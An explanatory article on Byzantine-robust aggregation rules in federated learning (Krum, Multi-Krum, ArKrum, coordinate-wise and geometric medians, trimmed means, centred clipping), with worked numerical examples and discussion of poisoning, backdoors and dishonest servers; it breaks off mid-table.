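# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning and how to audit the choice of rule

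## Federated learning and why averaging fails with one bad client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change. A central computer combines these changes, applies the result to the shared model and starts again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term and called the parties clients and the central computer the server. Google has trained models for its Android keyboard this way, and Apple has done so for speech recognition in Siri. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, also mention systems that learn from the medical records of several hospitals or the financial data of several banks.

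The server combines the clients' changes using a function called the aggregation rule. Most systems use some form of average, which a single faulty or hostile client can move to any value. Byzantine-robust rules limit that influence by discarding or down-weighting unusual contributions. This can also exclude or weaken honest contributions that happen to be unusual, and the protection depends on the server actually running the rule it announced.

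### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps.

1. The server selects clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, calculates which change to the model's parameters would reduce the error on them, makes a small step in that direction and moves on to the next batch.
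4. Each client sends the server its update, a vector with one number for every parameter, and the server combines the updates with the aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, which becomes the starting point of the next round.

Training a model on phones takes somewhere between 500 and 10,000 such rounds, by their estimate.

The standard rule is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. Suppose client i holds mᵢ records, all the clients in the round hold M records between them, and client i sends the update uᵢ. The server computes

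new model = old model + (m₁/M)·u₁ + (m₂/M)·u₂ + … + (mₙ/M)·uₙ

so a client with twice the records has twice the pull. The attraction is economy. Clients do a good deal of local training before they report, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method in which every client sends one gradient per round. The common starting point matters as well. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had grown from different random starts, the result was poor; with a shared start, the average beat both of its parents. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, still counted federated averaging and its variants among the most popular algorithms in use. The 2016 paper did mention clients that "send corrupted updates", but only in a list of practical problems that it left for others.

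In a cross-silo federation, the clients are 2 to 100 institutions, such as hospitals or banks, and normally all of them take part in every round. In a cross-device federation, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other small devices, and only a tiny fraction of them take part in each round. For one Japanese keyboard model, Google's older system used 6,500 phones a round for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. About 8.5 million phones contributed, each taking part a little over twice on average.

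That difference changes what one bad client can do. A hostile hospital in a federation of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, while a hostile phone supplies one update in 6,500 and soon drops out of the sample. Cross-device systems also often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compare individual updates.

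### Honest and Byzantine clients

An honest client follows the training program on its own data, while a Byzantine client may send anything, whether through malice, a crash or a calculation error. Here, n is the number of clients in a round, and f is the number of Byzantine clients that the operator sets the rule to tolerate. The operator has to choose f in advance, and the true number of Byzantine clients may be higher or lower.

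The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper on fault-tolerant computers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and his colleagues showed that, with unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Computer scientists already knew about the problem, and Lamport later explained that the main reason for the paper was to give it a new name.

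In federated learning, a central server sends every client the same model, so the clients automatically agree as long as the server is honest. The remaining requirement is that a few dishonest clients cannot produce a bad result. Lamport and colleagues found this condition hard to state exactly, and suggested meeting it with a majority vote or a median.

Statisticians had studied the same question for longer. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) traces robust statistics to papers by Tukey in 1960 and Huber in 1964. One corrupted value can shift a mean arbitrarily far but has a limited effect on a median, so the problem is easy to fix for a single column of numbers. It is harder to fix for a model update, which may have millions of dimensions, because the natural generalisations of the median are hard to compute in high dimensions.

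### Why every fixed weighted average fails

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, brought the point into machine learning with a proof that takes one line of algebra. Consider any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed, non-zero weight and adds up the results:

F = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

The plain average has this form, with every weight equal to 1/n. So does federated averaging within a round, with weights mᵢ/M. Now let client n be Byzantine, and let U be the outcome it wants. It sends

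uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − λ₂u₂ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Substituting this into the first formula cancels the other clients' terms, leaving F = U. Choosing different weights does not help. If client n has a smaller weight, it can send a larger vector, and to give it a weight of zero, the server must already know not to trust it. The same paper proposed a non-linear alternative, Krum, which Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, call the first aggregation rule with resilience guarantees.

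The proof by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, and that they can cooperate. A real attacker will often have to guess the sum of the others' updates, but this mainly makes its control over the average less precise. It can still move the average arbitrarily far by sending an enormous vector, because the average shifts by the attacker's weight λₙ times that vector.

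The failure of averaging is a worst-case result, which assumes the attacker can send any update. An attacker who can only falsify the labels in a client's training data, while unmodified software computes the update, has far less control over what is sent. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) deals with this narrower threat and cites a journal article whose title describes the mean as "more robust than robust aggregators" under such attacks when clients' data differ. An operator who can rule out hand-written updates therefore has a good argument for keeping the average, but most operators cannot, because the client controls the machine that does the training.

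Suppose seven clients train a model with one parameter, so each update is a single number. Five honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8, and two Byzantine clients send 10 each. The goal is to recover the honest average, which is 5.9/5 = 1.18. The plain average of all seven updates is 25.9/7 = 3.7, more than three times as large and well above anything an honest client sent.

The two attackers could also choose their updates more carefully. Suppose the first still sends 10, and the second knows that the other six updates, including that 10, add up to 15.9. If the second sends −24.16, the average of all seven updates is −1.18, which is the same size as the honest clients' average but in the opposite direction.

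The tens in the list are easy to reject, but 1.8 is harder to judge. It is an honest update, yet it lies 0.6 above its nearest honest neighbour, while the other four honest updates fall within a range of 0.4. Clients that send such updates are normal in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues treated the mismatch between one user's data and the population as a defining feature of the setting, and a hospital with unusual patients will send unusual updates for good reason. *SoK* (2024), a survey of methods for verifying federated learning among institutions, also warns that an outlying value may be rare but valid.

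Suppose the Byzantine clients now send 1.9 each instead of 10. The plain average is about 1.39, still 0.2 too high, and a rule would have to separate values only 0.1 apart to remove 1.9 but keep 1.8. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes such modern attacks, which craft plausible-looking updates that still bias the result.

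The server cannot check a client's update by repeating the training, because that would require the client's raw data (*OPFL*, 2026), which federated learning is designed to keep with the client. Most aggregation rules therefore use only the updates themselves, and a few also use a small reference dataset held by the server.

### Spoiled models and backdoors

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs or stop training from converging. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy intact. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark is present. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model labels every green car as a bird. An attacker can pursue either goal by tampering with training data or writing the update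 directly.

A backdoor is harder to detect than general damage to the model because it doesn't show up in test accuracy unless the tester happens to try the right input. It may also take fewer clients. Avent and colleagues cite experiments in which control of 10% of the participating devices was enough to plant a backdoor even though the server was looking for anomalies, and the poisoned updates behaved largely like ordinary ones. They add that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones. Robust rules try to keep the combined update near the honest average, but a backdoor may need only a small departure from it.

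*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats backdoors as much the weaker attack, because they affect only some inputs. This ranking makes sense for a keyboard that occasionally suggests the wrong word, but less so for a diagnostic model, where the few affected inputs might be the scans that show one kind of tumour.

### A bad server and the audit question

So far the fault has always lain with clients. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, and Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, observe that the well-known robust rules all take honest execution for granted. A dishonest server has plenty of options. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, describe servers that drop honest clients' updates, give chosen clients extra weight, alter updates before combining them,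 or side with hostile clients by preferring what they send. A better aggregation rule is no defence here, because the attacker is the party that runs it. (A server that combines the updates correctly but tries to read private information out of them is a threat to privacy, and secure aggregation is the usual answer to it.)

An honest operator can run the wrong rule by mistake, for example by setting f incorrectly or using an old version of the code. The clients would probably never find out, because each one usually sees only its own update and the next model.

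If the model moves by 1.2 in the earlier example with seven numbers, the server may have taken the middle value, which is 1.2, copied the update of the one client that sent 1.2, or made the number up. A client that sent 1.0 cannot tell which from the result, and it cannot redo the calculation because it does not have the other clients' updates. The participants, or an auditor acting for them, therefore need another way to check which rule produced the model they received.

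In 2024, Daly and colleagues wrote that existing federated systems offered little means of verifying what the server computes. Two years later, they reported that phone owners in Google's older system could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own devices but could not verify what ran on the server. In Google's new system, phones upload encrypted training data, which can be processed only inside secure server hardware and only by programs that Google has published in a public log, where outsiders can read them. However, Google built the system mainly to make its privacy guarantees checkable, and clients no longer compute updates.

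In the ordinary design, clients send updates and the server announces a rule. In 2019, Avent and colleagues identified a difficulty with proving that the server followed the rule. The server has to convince each client that it calculated correctly on the other clients' inputs, which that client is not supposed to see.

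## Computing Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum returns one client's update unchanged, choosing the one closest to its nearest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues developed it by combining two simpler ideas, neither of which works alone.

The first idea is to return the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one Byzantine client but not two, because one attacker can move the average of all the updates to the value the other sends. If the attackers in the seven-client example send 100 and 17.65, the average of all seven updates is 17.65. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the rule returns 17.65, which is almost ten times the largest honest update.

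The second idea is to examine every group of n − f updates and keep the most compact one. Distant updates then have no influence, but the number of groups grows exponentially. Seven clients with f = 2 form 21 groups, while 100 clients with f = 48 form about 9 × 10²⁸. Krum adds up squared distances as in the first idea, but only from each update to its nearest neighbours. This removes the influence of distant updates without searching through groups.

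### The algorithm

In each round, the server takes three steps.

1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates, by squaring the difference in each parameter and adding up the squares.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. This sum is the update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score.

If two updates tie, the server takes the one from the client with the lower identifier. If a client sends nothing, the server treats its update as a vector of zeros. Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

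The example has five honest clients and two Byzantine clients that each send the value 10. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
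| 1.8 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.64 | 1.49 |
| 10 (each of two) | 10, 1.8, 1.2 | 0 + 67.24 + 77.44 | 144.68 |

Each attacker has one neighbour at distance zero, the other attacker, but its other two neighbours are honest and far away. Krum returns 1.0, fairly close to the honest average of 1.18.

Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, so Krum is the special case m = 1. With m = 5, it leaves out the two tens and returns exactly 1.18. Blanchard and colleagues first described a slower procedure, in which the server runs Krum, removes the update it selects, and repeats until it has m updates. They mentioned the one-pass version only as an alternative that still needed a proof, but most people now use the name Multi-Krum for this version.

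### Why the winner cannot be far from the honest updates

Krum can select a Byzantine update, so the proof has to show that this does limited harm. It first bounds the scores of the honest clients. Each honest client has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 updates outside its neighbourhood. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any of the neighbours. A Byzantine neighbour therefore adds no more to an honest client's score than some honest update would, so every honest score has an upper bound that depends only on how far apart the honest updates are.

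A Byzantine winner must score no higher than any honest client, so the same upper bound applies to its score. At most f of its n − f − 2 neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. If n − 2f − 2 ≥ 1, the winner is guaranteed an honest neighbour. Its score then includes the squared distance to that neighbour's update, so it cannot be far from that update. This inequality is equivalent to n ≥ 2f + 3, which is Krum's condition.

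An operator who sets f = 3 with seven clients breaks this condition, which requires at least nine clients for that f. Each score then covers only two neighbours. If three attackers all send 10, each has the other two as its neighbours and scores zero, and Krum returns 10. The threshold is 2f + 3 partly because of how Krum counts neighbours. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that a version that ignores the f farthest updates, instead of f + 1, needs only n > 2f.

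Some researchers use Krum with fewer clients than it requires. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, divided simulated engine data among four clients and set f = 1, for which the minimum is five. When two of the four clients colluded, Krum was the only one of four rules that withstood the attack. Krum's proof does not support that result. With n = 4 and f = 1, each score covers a single neighbour, so two attackers who sent identical updates would both score zero. Krum could then select an honest update only if the two honest clients' updates were also identical.

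### What the 2017 theorem promises

Blanchard and colleagues assumed that each client sends a gradient, the vector that training follows to reduce the model's error, estimated from a small random batch of data. They called the property they proved (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Let g be the true gradient and E[F] the rule's average output over the random choice of batches. The main requirement is

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

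for some angle α below 90 degrees. In words, the output must on average point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, so that a small step reduces the error even when Byzantine clients take part. A second requirement limits the size of the output up to its fourth power, to rule out occasional enormous steps.

Krum has this property if n ≥ 2f + 3 and

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

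Here d is the number of parameters, and √d · σ is the typical length of the random error in an honest update. The condition requires this error to be small compared with the gradient, and η sets how small.

With seven clients and f = 2, η is about 7.3, so the error may be at most 14% of the gradient's length. The running example exceeds this limit. If 1.18 is the true gradient, the honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.34, or 29% of the gradient. Krum still gave a sensible answer there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. The limit shrinks quickly as f rises. With 100 clients, it is about 5% for f = 10 and 0.3% for f = 48, the largest f that Krum permits.

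Operators can reduce the random error by using larger batches, since four times as many examples halve it. Larger models have the opposite effect. In the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi, one of Krum's inventors, pointed to the factor √d and warned that in very high dimensions the permitted cone of directions around the gradient is extremely wide. An attacker can do damage while staying inside that cone.

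The condition also fails towards the end of training. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the random noise does not, and Byzantine clients can then exploit that noise to bias the choice. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small, not that it settles at a minimum. They also assumed that every honest client draws its data from the same distribution, which is usually untrue in federated learning. Later work, including the bounds that Bareilles and colleagues proved for Multi-Krum in 2026, instead measures error against the actual spread of the honest updates.

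### The original experiments

The first version of the Krum paper contained no experiments. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) added some in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the version for the NIPS machine-learning conference. According to NIPS's reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the experiments in the submitted draft used MNIST, with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and spambase, with 4,601 records for training a spam filter. Each honest client computed its update from a batch of only three examples.

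Krum performed far worse than plain averaging when there were no attackers, but clearly better when a third of the clients were Byzantine. One referee concluded that nobody should use Krum unless they were certain that at least a third of the clients would be Byzantine, and voted against the paper.

That conclusion goes too far. One Byzantine client can take control of the average, so averaging is safe at low attack rates only against weak or accidental faults. The referee's complaint about accuracy without attackers is harder to dismiss, because Krum's accuracy penalty applies in every round, including the many in which no client misbehaves.

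The batch size of three probably made Krum's disadvantage against averaging look unusually large, because Krum followed the gradient from three examples per round while averaging used three from every client. Another experiment in the draft varied the batch size and compared errors after 500 rounds. Another referee pointed out that even with batches of 100, 500 rounds amount to 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST, so the errors were measured early in training. The referee also called the datasets too small to need distributed training.

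The draft tested Multi-Krum only with m = n − f, although it presented m as a way to trade speed against resilience. The referee asked for other values and pointed out that m = n − f requires knowing how many clients are Byzantine. Bareilles and colleagues read the figures in the published paper as showing that Multi-Krum beats Krum in both robustness and speed.

Multi-Krum did better in later tests without attackers. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), a small neural network trained on MNIST reached about the same accuracy with Multi-Krum as with the mean, and larger batches narrowed the gap between rules. Such tests measure how much accuracy a rule loses when there are no attackers, but they cannot establish that the rule is safe. El Mhamdi made the more general point that experiments can prove a rule vulnerable, through a successful attack, but cannot prove it resilient.

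### What Krum costs

Krum keeps one client's update per round and discards the rest. If 100 honest clients send equally noisy, independent updates, their average has a tenth of the random error of a single update. Krum gives up most of that reduction, so training is noisier and usually needs more rounds. *Supplementary proofs : AGGREGATHOR*, a technical report on Multi-Krum, identifies this as the main factor slowing Krum. The loss is most obvious when every client is honest.

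The server also has more to compute, because comparing every pair of updates takes time proportional to n² · d, while averaging takes time proportional to n · d. Ten hospitals form only 45 pairs. A round with 6,500 phones, like those in Google's older keyboard system, has about 21 million, and comparing each pair requires a pass through every model parameter. At moderate scale, good engineering limits the overhead. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) reports a 19% overhead for its Multi-Krum system compared with standard TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot make these comparisons.

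The rule can also exclude honest clients whose data are unusual. In the example, the client that sent 1.8 has a score more than 16 times that of the selected client. If its data remain unusual, the rule will reject its update in every round, and the model will learn from its records only to the extent that other clients hold similar ones. This defeats the purpose of taking part for a hospital that joined a federation because its patients differ from everyone else's.

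Mitra and colleagues found a version of this conflict in their work on aircraft engines. A backdoor that hid signs of engine failure succeeded 94.9% of the time under ordinary averaging, and Krum reduced that rate by an order of magnitude. They then let each client keep its own final part of the model and applied Krum to the shared part. This lowered the backdoor's success rate to 2.8% but also slightly reduced accuracy. They attributed the lost accuracy to a tension between selecting one update and learning a shared representation from all of them.

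### Choosing m

Increasing m moves the rule from Krum towards the plain average. In the example, the output changes as follows:

| m | Updates averaged | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | the above and 0.8 | 1.025 |
| 5 | all five honest updates | 1.18 |
| 6 | the above and one 10 | 2.65 |
| 7 | all seven updates | 3.7 |

The output is exactly right at m = 5, which is n − f, and badly wrong at m = 6. If f Byzantine clients are present, a server that selects more than n − f updates must include at least one Byzantine update, and a server that selects fewer discards honest updates.

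The patent application on the method, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), likewise describes m as a trade-off between speed and resilience, and gives n − f as one choice. The library documented in *Krum / Multi-Krum* instead defaults to n − f − 2, which would give a result of 1.1 in the example. The patent application also covers a different compromise, in which the server chooses at random between plain averaging and Krum in each round, and averages less often as training goes on. A Byzantine client could still wreck the model in any averaging round.

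Even with m = n − f, Multi-Krum discards honest updates when nobody attacks. Suppose the two clients that sent 10 had been honest and sent 1.0 and 1.1. The average of all seven updates would be 1.14. Multi-Krum with f = 2 and m = 5 would still discard 1.8 and 0.8, the two updates with the highest scores, and return 1.08. In the original example, the client with unusual data was included in the average only because the attackers' two updates had the highest scores.

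Practitioners nevertheless prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it needs almost no extra computation once the server has the scores, and it recovers most of the accuracy and stability that Krum loses by relying on one client. Bareilles and colleagues cite eleven works as evidence of this preference, and some researchers no longer include Krum in their comparisons.

The theory of Multi-Krum developed more slowly. *Supplementary proofs : AGGREGATHOR* proved a weak form of resilience for Multi-Krum and related its slowdown to m and n. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues gave the first bounds on Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient, a stricter measure of worst-case error.

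### Guessing f

Both rules need a value for f, and the operator rarely knows the right one. Setting it too low lets distant updates into the scores. With f = 0 in the example, each score covers five neighbours, so every honest client's score includes at least one update of 10. The honest client nearest to 10 then has the lowest score, and Krum returns 1.8, the least typical honest update, instead of the 1.2 it returns with f = 1.

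In Flower, a popular open-source framework for federated learning, the Krum code sets the number of malicious clients to zero by default, according to Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*. An operator who enables Krum without changing this default gets the rule's drawbacks with much less of its protection.

Setting f too high is safer against distant updates, but Multi-Krum with m = n − f then discards more clients' work in every round, whether or not those clients are Byzantine. A higher f also makes the theorem's limit on honest noise much stricter. In their patent application, Blanchard and colleagues suggest adjusting the number of neighbours to the strength of the suspicion, for example by counting more neighbours when some suspect machines have missed only a minor security update. This still requires a judgement about each machine, which an operator of thousands of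 phones cannot make.

### ArKrum and the attempt to estimate f

In *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, Yang and Imam (2025) tried to replace the guess for f with an estimate made from the updates. For each update, their earlier rule, rKrum, sorts the squared distances to the others and splits the list where the values on each side are closest to their own mean. The position of the split gives an estimate of f. Extreme attackers can distort the estimate. If the distances are 1, 10 and 1,000, the best split separates the last from the other two, and the estimate misses the attacker at 10.

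The new rule, ArKrum, removes extreme distances before making the split, but its published description gives two different thresholds. In the pseudocode, the server drops any distance greater than the median plus the gap between the median and the smallest distance. The formula in the text instead adds that gap to the smallest distance, which gives the median, so the server would drop almost half the distances. The two versions can produce different estimates of f from the same updates.

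Either way, the filter can exclude honest clients. For the client that sent 1.0 in the example, the sorted squared distances are 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.64, 81 and 81, including the zero distance to itself. The median is 0.04 and the looser threshold is 0.08, so the server excludes the honest client's 1.8 along with the two values of 10.

After the split, the server calculates Krum scores with a separate estimate of f for every update. It picks the update with the lowest score and averages the n − f updates nearest to it, where f is the chosen update's own estimate. The separate estimates can give an update an advantage unrelated to how central it is, because a higher estimate makes the score a sum over fewer neighbours, which tends to lower it. Yang and Imam give no counterpart to the 2017 theorem for the new rule.

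They tested ArKrum with 100 clients, 48 of them Byzantine, over 200 rounds. The tasks were recognising digits in MNIST and telling positive from negative tweets. In two of the three attacks, the Byzantine clients sent or added random noise. Against these, ArKrum did about as well as a form of Multi-Krum that was given the correct f, which is a good result for a rule that has to estimate it. Both were more accurate and more stable than Krum, especially when the clients' data differed. But there were 48 attackers throughout, so the tests give little evidence of how well ArKrum would estimate f with only five attackers, or none.

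In the third attack, Byzantine clients trained on false labels. Every Krum variant failed on both tasks, whether or not the clients' data were similar. Plain averaging also failed, except on MNIST with dissimilar data. Yang and Imam explain that false labels produce believable updates that cluster together, which makes them look central.

The seven-number example reproduces the effect if the two Byzantine clients send 0.7 instead of 10. The honest value 0.8 then gains two close neighbours, and Krum selects it with a score of 0.06. Multi-Krum with m = 5 includes both attackers and returns 0.86. The plain average of 1.04 is closer than either result to the honest average of 1.18. A better estimate of f would not help, since f = 2 is already correct.

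ArKrum may also be fragile against attackers who know how Krum works. *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an individual developer's test page, reports that ArKrum's lowest accuracy on MNIST was 9.6%, about the same as guessing randomly among ten digits, under an attack designed against Krum. Across the same set of attacks, the lowest accuracies for Krum and Multi-Krum were 90.9% and 93.8%. This is a single informal benchmark, and its version of ArKrum may differ from the one Yang and Imam ran. For now, if an operator can justify an upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients, the evidence better supports using Multi-Krum with f set to that limit.

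## Computing medians, trimmed means, clipping and trust-weighted averages

Krum and Multi-Krum accept or reject each client's update as a whole. Other rules work on one parameter at a time, limit how far any client can shift the result, or compare each update with a reference the server trusts. The table applies the main ones to the running example, in which five honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8 (average 1.18) and two Byzantine clients send 10 each. As before, d is the number of parameters.

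| Rule | Output | What the server must supply | Work per round grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 | f | n² · d |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.2 | nothing | n · d · log n |
| Trimmed mean | 1.37 | f | n · d · log n |
| Geometric median | 1.2 | a stopping point | n · d per step |
| Centred clipping | 1.23 | a reference point and a radius | n · d per step |
| Bulyan | none: it needs 11 clients for f = 2 | f | n² · d |
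| FLTrust | the server's own update | a clean dataset | n · d, plus one training run |

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes all the clients' values for one parameter, returns the middle one, and does the same for every other parameter. If uᵢ[j] is client i's value for parameter j, the output is

F[j] = median(u₁[j], u₂[j], …, uₙ[j]).

In the example, the median is 1.2, the fourth of the seven sorted values. With an even number of clients, the server averages the two middle values.

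The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the n − 2f that remain. With f = 2, the server drops 0.8, 1.0 and both tens, and the average of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8 is 1.37. This is too high because the server dropped the two lowest honest values along with the two tens.

The median and the trimmed mean both stay within the range of the honest values. For the trimmed mean, at most f values can exceed the highest honest one, and the server drops the top f, so any Byzantine value that remains lies between two honest values. An attacker therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. If the two Byzantine clients sent 1.9 instead of 10, neither output would change. The trimmed mean depends on the choice of f. With f = 1, one of the 10s remains and the output is 3.02. The median has no such setting and works as long as fewer than half the clients are Byzantine.

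Protection alone is a low bar. A server that always returned zero would be immune to attack and would learn nothing, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They asked how accurate a model can be when each of n clients holds k records and a fraction α of the clients is Byzantine. For problems with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, they showed that no method can bring the error below the order of

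(1/√k) · (α + 1/√n).

The trimmed mean achieves this, while the median adds a further error of order 1/k. The median of lopsided data differs from the mean (for the five honest values, the median is 1.1 and the mean is 1.18), and adding clients does not remove the difference. The extra error is negligible for hospitals with 10,000 records each. For 6,500 phones with 100 records each, it is 0.01, ignoring constants, which is about eight times the ordinary sampling error. These results assume that all the records come from the same distribution.

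Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) also favour the trimmed mean in *Fixing by Mixing*. They compared rules by their robustness coefficient, which is the worst-case squared distance between the output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. The trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero as f becomes a smaller share of n, but the coefficients of Krum and both kinds of median do not. When f = 0, the trimmed mean is the average, while Krum still returns one client's update and the median a middle value.

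Both coordinate-wise rules also need less computation than Krum in large rounds. Sorting the values that 6,500 phones send for one parameter takes roughly 80,000 comparisons, while Krum needs 21 million pairwise differences for the same parameter.

A drawback of taking the median of each parameter separately is that the server can combine values that no client sent together. Suppose three clients train a model with two parameters and send (1, 8), (2, 1) and (9, 3). The server returns (2, 3), which takes its first value from the second client and its second value from the third. The plain average, (4, 4), is also a point that no client sent, but it reflects all three updates.

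The effect can be worse with three parameters. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), two of the three values for each parameter are zero, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't change. The average would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Hospitals with different specialities could produce updates like these.

Small errors also add up across parameters. If an attacker shifts each of a million parameters by 0.1, the output moves a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the resulting increase in error at a factor of √d over the best known estimators, where d is the number of parameters. The coefficients of Allouah and colleagues do not contain d because they divide by the honest variance summed over all parameters, which normally grows with d. The two results are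 compatible because the 2022 paper measures the spread only in the direction where it is widest.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the median and trimmed mean as simple, fast and good in low dimensions. The trimmed mean is a better choice than Krum when there are many clients and the operator can justify an upper limit on the number of Byzantine ones, because it averages n − 2f values instead of relying on one client. The median suits an operator who cannot name a limit and has a small model.

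### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

F = the y that minimises ‖y − u₁‖ + ‖y − u₂‖ + … + ‖y − uₙ‖.

Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the plain average. Without the squares, every client's update pulls on the result with the same force regardless of distance, so an update of 10 pulls no harder than one of 1.8. In one dimension, the pulls balance at the ordinary median, 1.2.

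The geometric median has no general formula in multiple dimensions, so the server usually approximates it step by step with Weiszfeld's algorithm.

1. Start with a guess y, such as the plain average.
2. Give each update the weight 1/‖uᵢ − y‖, so that distant updates count for less.
3. Replace y with the weighted average of the updates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until y barely moves.

On the seven numbers, the guess goes from 3.7 to 2.42 and then to 1.79. The next step moves it by less than 0.01, because the guess is now so close to the honest value 1.8 that 1.8 has far more weight than all the other values combined. A server that stopped as soon as progress slowed would report 1.78. With more steps, the guess moves away from 1.8 and settles at 1.2. Implementations often set a minimum distance to avoid such large weights. That minimum, the starting guess and the stopping point all affect the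 output, so two servers that both run "the geometric median" can return different models.

This rule needs no f, and it treats an update as a whole. For the three clients whose updates each changed a different parameter, it returns one third in each position, as the average does. It suits an operator who has too many clients for pairwise comparisons and no good estimate of f. However, its robustness coefficient, like Krum's, stays high even when attackers are rare.

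### Centred clipping

Centred clipping keeps every client but limits how far each can pull. The server chooses a reference point v, typically the previous round's output, and a radius τ. It shortens any update that lies more than τ from v until it is exactly τ away, then averages:

F = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (uᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖uᵢ − v‖).

With v = 1.0, the differences from v are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 9 and 9, and clipping at τ = 0.5 reduces the last three to 0.5 each. The mean of the clipped differences is 1.6/7, or about 0.23, so the output is about 1.23. Each Byzantine client moved the result by 0.5/7, or about 0.07, and could not have moved it further by sending a larger number. The client that sent 1.8 also contributed about 0.07, whereas Krum would have excluded its value.

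The server can repeat the step with the output as the new reference point, but this doesn't always help. In the example, a second step gives 1.33 and later steps approach 1.4, which is further from the honest average. A poor reference point can also slow training. If v is 0, every update lies beyond the radius and the output is 0.5 whatever the clients' exact values, so training needs several rounds to catch up.

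Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) tested four of these rules in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*. They trained a network on MNIST with 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine, and gave each client images of only two of the ten digits. The table shows the range of accuracy across four attacks, without privacy protection. The last column shows results when the server also blended each client's update with the previous round's output before aggregating, which they call server-side momentum.

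| Rule | Accuracy without server-side momentum | Accuracy with it |
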